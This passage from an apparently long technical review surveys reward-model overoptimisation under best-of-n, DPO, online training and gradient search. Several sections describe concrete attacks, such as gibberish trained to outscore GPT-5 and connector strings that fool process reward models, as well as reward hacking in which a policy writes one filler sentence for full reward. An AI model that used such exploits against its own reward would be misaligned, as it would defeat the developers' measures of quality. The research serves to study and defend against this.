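The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), because high rewards are rare under a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those. Moving much further than log(pM) nats therefore risks overoptimisation with no benefit.

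To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then optimised against each proxy both by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by approximating the tilted policy from the same responses. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any optimisation strength.

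This peak rose almost linearly with the square root of log M. R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, was 0.992 under best-of-n and 0.991 under tilting for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and 0.972 and 0.970 for the largest proxy. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy nearly as well, at 0.990 and 0.988, so ten proxies are too few to settle the exact form. Improvement is slow under either form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

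These fits describe how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of training data, not whether best-of-n and tilting give the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. The two methods also agree partly because they reweight the same 8,192 responses. As β approaches zero, tilting puts all its weight on the highest-scoring response, the same one best-of-8,192 returns. On this set, no density ratio can exceed 8,192 and no KL divergence can exceed 9.01 nats. An exploit with a base probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly not be in the set.

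Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, leaving that to future work. But their results suggest that, within the responses a policy already writes, the reward model and its data largely determine how much either optimiser can gain. If an ideal KL-penalised policy behaves much like best-of-n, the larger differences that Gao and colleagues saw may come from training, which samples from a policy that keeps changing and updates weights shared by all prompts.

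### Measuring reinforcement learning in samples

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses a more practical unit, the "exchange rate", which is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the starting model is as accurate as one sample from the trained model. Bhatnagar measured it by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a version trained using a form of GRPO. The reward came from an automatic detector that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, not from a learned model of human preferences.

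An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges passed it. On 398 new prompts, a single image was correct 41.2% of the time when it came from the starting model and 68.0% when it came from the trained model. The exchange rate would be 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) if the selection procedure always found a correct image when one existed. When a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters chose the image instead, accuracy was 58.8% with 16 images and 60.3% with 32. This was still below the trained model's 68.0%, so the exchange rate was above 32.

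The training reward was no better at choosing images. On the 258 prompts about objects that the detector recognises, best-of-16 with this reward raised accuracy from 27.2% to 43.2%, while reinforcement learning on the same reward reached 54.6% with a single image. Part of the gap may come from the judges, one of which resembles the training reward, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that training on many prompts can change what a model produces in ways that selection on one prompt can't.

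The average exchange rate also hides large differences between prompts. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. A person looking through eight images from the starting model found a correct one for 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, about three images from the starting model were enough to match the trained model.

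For a few prompts, no practical n was enough. Within 128 attempts, the trained model produced a correct image for 20 prompts that the starting model never got right, and the reverse happened for 3. Bhatnagar then gave the starting model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, and it succeeded on 10. Most of the remaining prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The automatic judges may have wrongly rejected some correct images. Even so, reinforcement learning made some images common that selection would rarely or never have found, and the average of 7.5 does not show this.

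The comparison also changed with the judge. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-16 selection by the vision-language model minus the accuracy of a single image from the trained model. All four rows use the same images.

| Judge | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People | −5.5 |
| Detector | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | +0.5 |
| Both automatic judges must pass the image | −10.1 |

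In a second check with new images, people found a difference of −6.5 points. The detector therefore overstated the advantage of reinforcement learning, and the vision-language model removed it.

Each automatic judge's errors favoured the method that had used a similar model. The detector passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images from best-of-16. It used the same colour classifier as the training reward, though replacing the classifier did not fully remove the imbalance. The vision-language judge passed 34.7% of the wrong images from best-of-16 but only 18.8% of the trained model's. Another vision-language model had picked each best-of-16 image from 16 candidates, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that such models miss.

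The gold-reward method has the same weakness. If two optimisers exploit the errors shared by the gold and proxy models to different degrees, the gold scores can rank the wrong one higher, even at equal optimisation strength. Bhatnagar recommends using a different kind of judge from both the training reward and the model that selects the images, or checking the selected images by hand.

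## Direct preference optimisation: failure away from the preference data

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning apply the reward model to responses that the policy has just generated. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it can't find and reinforce a new response that the reward model overrates. DPO policies still get worse if training goes too far, because the loss constrains the policy very little on responses outside those pairs.

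### The implicit reward

The derivation of DPO starts from the tilted policy, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

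The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The quantity β · log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. A DPO policy is therefore also a reward model, and training fits it to the preference pairs in the same way as a separate reward model.

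Small values of β allow the policy to change greatly from the reference model. To predict a 95% preference for the chosen response, the implicit rewards must differ by 2.94. This requires the chosen response's density ratio to be 19 times the rejected one's when β is 1, and about 6 trillion times when β is 0.1.

If each pair has a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of losses that move this gap towards a target, which is infinite for DPO and finite and fixed for the related method IPO. The paper's own loss can set the target from the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, which DPO ignores.

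### When a reward model is involved

The name DPO covers several procedures, and a reward model has a different role in each. If human annotators choose between the responses, there is no separate reward model whose robustness DPO could test. Training a reward model on the same pairs and running PPO against it would compare two ways of using a dataset. Dai and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO because PPO suffered severe overoptimisation. They regard DPO's overoptimisation as a different problem, since DPO doesn't use a reward model to evaluate responses found by exploration.

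In offline DPO with a fixed reward model, the developer samples responses before training and uses the reward model to label the pairs. The same reward model can then be meaningfully compared under DPO, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but DPO tests only how it ranks these fixed responses. If the trained policy later writes a bad response, the developer can score it with the reward model. A high score reveals an error that other optimisers could exploit. A low score is correct, so the fault lies in how DPO generalised from the pairs.

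Online DPO samples new response pairs from the current policy during training and labels them with the reward model. Iterative DPO does the same at longer intervals. These versions give the closest comparison with PPO or GRPO, because the reward model scores responses from a policy that has already trained against it. Responses that exploit the reward model can therefore become more common as training continues, as they can in reinforcement learning.

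### How both responses can lose probability

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the dataset contains one preference pair. The table shows the DPO loss for that pair under different policies, with β = 1.

| Policy | Chosen response | Rejected response | Response outside the data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% | 0.095 |
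| Policy B | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.095 |
| Policy C | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 0.010 |

Policy A does what the developer presumably wanted. In Policy B, the chosen response has lost three quarters of its probability, but the loss is the same because the chosen response is still ten times as likely as the rejected one. Policy C raises that ratio to 100 and has the lowest loss, but it almost always writes the third response, which nobody has compared with anything. The loss would be the same whether that response was excellent or terrible.

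The KL-penalised objective would distinguish A from B, since their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.31 and 1.15 nats. DPO does not distinguish them because the data don't cover all the responses. Adding comparisons between the third response and the other two would restore the distinction. In real text generation, the dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

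Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example in which one annotator prefers the first of two responses and another prefers the second. A third response is absent from the data. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on the third. The researchers prove that, under similar conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving weight to responses outside the data.

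They also tested whether training moves probability in this way. They used a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. The preference data was a single pair of paths, with one preferred over the other. After the network had learned to imitate the preferred path, DPO and two related methods made both paths in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data. Language models may do the same partly because the two responses in a pair often share words and structure, so an update against one can also lower the probability of the other.

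The chosen response's probability can fall even when training has not failed. Developers often start by training the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses. If it learns to imitate them well, those responses resemble its own typical output, so any substantial change to the policy must lower their log-probability on average. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted quality against the size of this fall, quality first rose and then declined.

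In reinforcement learning, a bad response becomes more likely because the reward model scores it highly, whereas offline DPO can make a bad response more likely without any reward model having scored it. A more accurate reward model would not help with this failure unless it changed the labels on the existing pairs.

### Decline within one pass through the data

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss stops falling once the implicit reward gap reaches a set margin. For each method they tried seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, and tested four checkpoints during training as well as the final policy.

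For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as smaller values of β let the policy move further in KL divergence. With a weak KL constraint, quality in most runs peaked after only 25% of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Repeated training on the same examples can't explain this decline, because it began before training repeated any pair.

The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately and moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did. IPO was the least prone to decline, and showed little or no decline with the largest model. IPO's finite target doesn't fully explain the difference, because SLiC also has one and performed much like DPO.

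The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so this is weak evidence that DPO's performance declines in the same way as reinforcement learning's.

Ordinary training statistics would not have revealed the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no correlation with the training loss or with the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so verbosity was not the only problem.

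### Pessimism without a reward model

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy called PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They measure coverage as in the best-of-n analysis, but with the process that generated the data in place of the reference policy. Guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy it could learn, including policies that mostly produce responses missing from the data. PEPO's guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy the developer wants to match.

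PEPO splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a slightly altered loss that requires smaller reward gaps. To generate text, it weights each response based on the lowest probability any policy assigns to it. If three policies give a response probabilities of 20%, 15% and 0.1%, its weight is about 0.1% before rescaling. A response that only one policy has learned to favour therefore stays rare. This works less well if all the policies make the same mistake, which is possible because they start from the same model.

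The proof makes the strong assumptions that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward lies within fixed limits, and the policy can adjust the probability of every response separately. The bound on lost reward shrinks as the dataset grows, but increases in proportion to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. At that size, the bound is too large to be useful for a real language model, and the theorem would require more than 8,000 separate policies. Barla and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to general policies.

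In their experiments, they trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2 instructions. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every starting model. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, and two or three policies were enough to prevent the decline.

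At its best epoch, PEPO reached 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. A version of DPO based on the chi-squared divergence reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding a term that rewards imitating the chosen responses gave 69.7% and 72.4%. The guarantees for these two alternatives require knowing how the data was generated, which was not known here because UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, some of them proprietary. Splitting the data further made PEPO worse with two of the starting models because each policy then had less training data.

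### Selecting answers and selecting training pairs

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, compared how well reward models select finished answers and how well they select DPO data. They used medical exam questions with known answers. For each question, a language model explored a tree of reasoning steps, and the researchers scored each step by the balance of correct and incorrect paths leading from it. They used these scores to build DPO pairs, which taught a model to prefer successful corrections of its own errors to unsuccessful ones.

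They then trained reward models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the scored reasoning. The reward models helped when combined with voting to choose among several answers at test time. When the researchers used them to select DPO training data, none beat the baseline that used the tree scores directly.

The two tests used the reward models for different tasks, so their apparent success under best-of-n and failure under DPO don't isolate the effect of the optimiser. The reward models were trained to imitate tree scores that already incorporated the correct answers to the training questions, so on training data they could add little except errors. New questions had no answer key, so even an imperfect estimate was useful. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that the tree scores were the better signal for training, and they don't attribute the result to reward hacking.

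### Offline and online training on one reward model

Controlled comparisons of offline DPO, online DPO and PPO on one reward model are scarce, especially ones that track a gold reward throughout training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close, but uses GRPO instead of PPO. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model, on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores themselves.

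Offline DPO used only responses from the starting policy. The semi-online versions updated the response-generating model every 5 or 10 training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. The table gives results on two sets of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 21.3 | 27.8 |
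| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

With the same reward model and starting policy, new samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Whether online DPO or GRPO scored higher depended on the benchmark and the judge. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher when GPT-4o was the judge, but online DPO scored higher, by 62.8 to 59.1, when the judge was an older version of GPT-4.

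Offline DPO lagged on mathematics even though the reward came from checking the final answer against the correct one, which suggests that reward model errors don't explain the gap. Accuracy on Math500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. Updating the generator only every 100 steps gave 58.9%. Offline DPO probably did worse because its pairs no longer matched what the policy was writing.

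The similarity between online DPO and GRPO also has a theoretical basis. Sun and colleagues show that if the responses come from the current policy, one loss in their family gives exactly the same update as RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. Their own comparisons used the same reward model for training and final evaluation, so they test how efficiently each method raises the score but can't reveal overoptimisation.

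Lanchantin and colleagues used outside judges, but they chose the checkpoint from each run with the highest length-adjusted score from Athene-RM-8B. These checkpoints were still much better than the starting policy, so overoptimisation had not cancelled the gains by that point. The results don't show whether quality had already peaked or what further training would have done.

Some developers run offline DPO first and then continue with online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training, in which a large β keeps the policy close to its reference, amplifies reward hacking in the online stage.

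### Overoptimisation under online DPO

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a clear case of overoptimisation under online DPO. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model estimated how likely the task was to succeed given each action. Choudhury trained this model on the outcomes of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), then used it to rank the policy's responses for online DPO.

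With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, task success began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would expose the problem, but their scores all rose together.

Choudhury suggests that too few rollouts can cause this failure, and studies reward models trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts. However, the paper plots process reward alongside task success only for 10,000 rollouts. For 70,000, it plots only success, in a test of two loss functions that performed about equally well. The paper says in one place that the main training runs used 10,000 rollouts and in another that they used 70,000, so those runs don't show whether too few rollouts cause the failure.

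Another experiment gives indirect support. With 10,000 rollouts, success under online DPO fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then used 70,000 rollouts of an existing policy to estimate how much each action improved on that policy's expected result. With these estimates mixed in, success rose steadily to 82%. The extra data probably reduced the noise, but the change also gave the reward model a different target, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

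The main experiments repeated the whole process three times, each time training a new reward model on rollouts from the latest policy. The table gives success on 134 unfamiliar games. In the last column, a reward model chose the best of 16 responses at each turn. For each trained policy, this was the model that online DPO had just used.

| Policy | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 67.9% |
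| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

In the first round, online DPO levelled off at 73.9%, which Choudhury attributes to overoptimisation. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model still won 14 more games when applied to the resulting policy, compared with only 4 more when applied to the starting policy. Selecting with the reward model could therefore still find better actions after training against it had stopped helping, though the gain depended heavily on the policy.

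The situations used in training mattered too. Choudhury repeated the first round with the same starting policy, reward model and optimiser, but took half the game situations from an expert's play. Peak success rose from 73.9% to 82%. In a separate run, Choudhury prompted the policy to try different strategies during sampling, and success peaked at 84%. Peak success with online DPO can therefore change by 8 to 10 percentage points even when the reward model, optimiser and starting weights stay the same.

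## Gradient-based and adversarial search

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's error only after a policy has written a response that triggers it. Adversarial search can avoid this limit by optimising the reward model's input directly.

### What a gradient adds

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. If e stands for all the embeddings in a response, a small change δ alters the score by approximately

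r(e + δ) − r(e) ≈ ∇r(e) · δ

The gradient ∇r(e) has one entry for every number in every embedding and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, one gradient gives 409,600 slopes. Scoring a sampled response gives a single number, which doesn't show which changes would raise the score.

Gradient-based search is harder on text because most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. One solution is to treat each position as a mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, then gradually force each mixture towards a single token. This procedure doesn't keep the text fluent unless the searcher adds a penalty for implausible text. Most possible sequences are gibberish, and preference datasets contain almost no gibberish, so a reward model has little data from which to learn how to score it.

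Search methods differ in whether they use gradients or only scores, and in whether their outputs stay close to what a generative model would plausibly produce.

| | Close to plausible output | Any output |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | Training an image generator on the reward model's gradients | Optimising a token sequence to add to an answer |
| Uses only scores | Training a language model to write overrated answers | Training a language model whose output is scrambled before scoring |

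### Gradient search on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* reports a gradient search against three process reward models. The researchers searched for a single 100-token sequence that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. They then added the sequence to eight solutions to the 2025 problems.

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, before | 2024 solutions, after | 2025 solutions, before | 2025 solutions, after |
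|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The sequences that worked on the smallest model consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The Qwen model looks robust because the search ended with a lower score than it started with. But when the researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the same Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

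That sentence contains no mistake, so the Qwen model, which scores a solution by its worst step, did not penalise it. The gradient search could not have found this exploit, because it could only insert tokens into solutions that already contained a mistake. The paper says its gradient attack establishes a worst-case bound, but ordinary reinforcement learning did far more damage to the Qwen model. A search that ends below its starting score has also failed to optimise, and a better search might have succeeded.

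### High scores for gibberish

A search can also succeed without the reward model's gradients. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an attacking language model on only a reward model's scores, with no KL penalty. Before scoring each response, they replaced its tokens using a fixed substitution, so the attacker's fluent text reached the reward model as gibberish. In one version, the substitution was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, they decoded the attacker's token IDs with the reward model's tokenizer, which assigns those IDs to different pieces of text.

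Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model ranked first on the accuracy benchmark RewardBench 2. They repeated the experiment on a Qwen-based model from the same series. The table gives mean rewards on 100 test prompts and the share of responses that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based: mean reward | Llama-based: above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean reward | Qwen-based: above GPT-5 |
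|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answer | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attacker, mismatched tokenizers | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attacker, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 26.3-point gap between scores of +43.78 and +17.48 means odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response, which repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages, scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's answer.

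Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model does not simply overrate unfamiliar text. High-scoring gibberish is rare, and the attacker needed training to find it. Before training, the attacker's responses with the shuffled vocabulary scored −18.15 on average, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's.

Leaving natural language seems to have been the decisive step. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and an ordinary policy almost never samples gibberish. The substitution left the training algorithm and the reward model unchanged but moved the starting point to text that preference data doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the substitution, so they did not measure its contribution directly. This attack used less information than the gradient search on the larger Skywork process model but was far more successful, although the two attacks had different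 targets. The results show that keeping a reward model's weights secret is not enough to protect it from someone who can query its scores.

The high scores also depended on length. In the experiment with mismatched tokenizers, Zhang and colleagues scored the responses truncated at intervals of 256 tokens. The average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, so a check of only the first thousand tokens would have missed the problem. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about +7 to above +30.

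### Overrated answers in ordinary language

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, sent the attacker's text to the reward model unscrambled. They wanted responses that the target reward model overrates, not just responses that it rates highly, so they used a second reward model as a check. The attacker, which started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned by reinforcement learning to maximise

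R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is greater than 1. This reward applied only if R₁ exceeded the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt. In a test with a gold reward model, removing that condition reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to zero, and giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16%.

The researchers attacked three large reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model gave the higher score to the response that human judges considered worse. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate for policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

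| Reward model | What it overrated | Adversarial attacker | Ordinary training, continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The judges rated only 50 samples per method, and the result depends on which judge is used. With Llama 405B as the judge, the success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model was 24%. The researchers warn that the exploits may also fool language-model judges.

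Each reward model had a different weakness, and the exploits rarely worked on another model. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Their method partly explains this. When they attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, they used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second reward model and rewarded the attacker for responses that this second model scored low. A response that both models overrated would have earned the attacker little. The search therefore misses shared errors, as the researchers acknowledge, so its results can't show how common those errors are.

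#### Training on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues then paired each exploit, labelled as rejected, with an ordinary response labelled as chosen. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

The new reward models made later RLHF more stable. Policies trained against them kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiments with a gold reward model, peak gold reward was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that it declined less afterwards. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer comparing the reward models by accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement.

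All of these retrained reward models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that the three large models could be repaired in the same way. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Using many more than 1,000 exploits made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another.

### Gradients and scores in image generation

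Image generators allow a closer comparison of optimisers on one reward model, because images consist of continuous values and the gradient does not have to be converted into tokens. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often about 50. A developer can use backpropagation through the reward model to calculate how the finished image's score depends on the generator's weights, then change the weights to raise the score. Policy-gradient training of the same generator uses only the scores of finished images.

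Backpropagation raises the proxy reward much faster than policy-gradient training does. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) compares AlignProp, a backpropagation method, with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. When the reward was a predictor of aesthetic ratings, AlignProp raised the average score on the training prompts from 5.73 to 8.94, and DDPO raised it to 7.18. On a reward model trained on human preferences, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that DDPO took about 23 hours to reach.

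This faster optimisation can also make a generator's images lose variety. When AlignProp backpropagated through all the denoising steps, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Randomly varying the number of steps prevented this. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced another backpropagation method, DRaFT, which also needed far fewer images than DDPO. Its images improved at first, then became high-scoring near copies of one another.

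Studies disagree on whether people like the results. In the AlignProp study, raters preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's for quality 82.4% of the time. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found the opposite when it compared five training methods on a preference model called ImageReward. The table shows the three relevant methods.

| Training | ImageReward score | Rank in human preference, out of five |
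|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | – |
| ReFL (backpropagation) | 1.290 | 4 |
| DRaFT (backpropagation) | 0.818 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 1 |

ReFL had the highest proxy reward, but people ranked its images below those from policy gradient. DRaFT and policy gradient ended with almost the same proxy reward, yet people preferred the policy-gradient images. The backpropagation methods often produced excessive detail and high-frequency noise. The researchers suggest that direct access to the reward model's gradients makes exploitation more likely.

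However, neither study isolates the effect of the optimiser. The policy-gradient run in the ImageReward comparison also kept training the generator on its original objective to prevent overoptimisation. In the AlignProp study, DDPO had raised the human-preference reward only from 2.74 to 2.87, while AlignProp had reached 3.30, so the raters were comparing a heavily trained generator with one that had hardly changed.

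*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared images from AlignProp and DDPO at the same proxy reward, an aesthetic score of about 7. The style, backgrounds and sunlight were saturated in both sets. Running DDPO with 100 weight updates per epoch instead of 2, and a lower learning rate, sped up learning but made overoptimisation worse, as measured by reward models not used in training. Overoptimisation can therefore depend on the settings of a policy-gradient method as well as on whether the optimiser uses the reward model's gradients or only its scores.

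Later results also show that neither policy-gradient training nor reward backpropagation always has the same outcome. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes policy-gradient runs in which images developed stripes, or in which lettering covered more and more of the picture when the reward was for correct text. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) reports that ReFL and a version of DRaFT raised both the training reward and all four scores not used in training on three newer generators. Those four scores also come from automatic evaluators, which may share errors with the training reward.

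*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising expected reward without restriction leads to collapse, whichever method is used. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes gradient-based training as riskier. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that backpropagation reaches high proxy rewards sooner, which leaves less time to notice a problem. There is only weak evidence that it does more harm at the same proxy reward.

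What the optimiser can change may matter more. According to *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025), methods that optimise pixels, or the generator's compressed representation of them, tend to achieve high reward by producing meaningless noise. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar result with text when they no longer restricted their attacker to natural language.

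### Does ordinary training reach the same exploits?

Adversarial inputs matter wherever outsiders can submit text for scoring, even if no trained policy would ever write them. This happens, for instance, when a developer uses a reward model to filter training data from the internet. With best-of-n, developers have good reason to disregard such inputs, because no practical number of samples would include the string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient-guided search.

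The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because training changes the policy. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against their fine-tuned mathematics judge, the policy ended up writing gibberish, although they had not set out to attack the judge.

Some exploits are probably much easier to reach than others. The mathematics judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer, so the policy earned the full reward the first time it wrote one. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is probably harder to reach. Their attacker's early gibberish averaged −18.15, and even the first 1,792 tokens of its finished responses, with mismatched tokenizers, scored below GPT-5's answers. A policy that already wrote good answers would lose reward by moving towards such gibberish, and GRPO would push it back. Whether a policy reaches an exploit therefore depends both on the exploit's probability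 under the starting policy and on whether a series of small changes, each scoring higher than the last, leads to it from ordinary answers.

Bukharin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. With a gold reward model as the judge, their attacker succeeded on 100% of test prompts, while ordinary reinforcement learning, continued well past its best point, succeeded on 7.6%. The overtrained policies often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary training of that length therefore did not find most of the exploits that the search found. The runs lasted only 150 steps in this setting and 240 with the real reward models, so longer training might have found more.

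Adversarial training let RLHF run two to three times as long, which suggests some overlap between the attacker's exploits and those that RLHF finds. But training the reward model on answers taken from unrelated prompts also worked quite well, so part of the benefit may come from training on any unsuitable text labelled as bad.

*Reward Under Attack* offers a more specific sign of overlap. The smallest Skywork model gave high scores to flawed solutions followed by strings of connectors and formatting. GRPO training against the same model raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, while accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the reward to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Both optimisers seem to have exploited the reward model's tendency to give higher scores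 to text that sounds like reasoning, though they produced very different text. A stronger test would track how the probability of exploits found by search changes while a policy trains normally against the same reward model.

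## The policy being trained: capability and similarity to the reward model

The same optimiser can find an exploit when training one policy and miss it when training another, because policies differ in what they already write and what they can learn to write. A more capable policy can reach more exploits, but it can also get more reward without them, so greater capability may increase or reduce exploitation.

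### Which exploits a policy reaches

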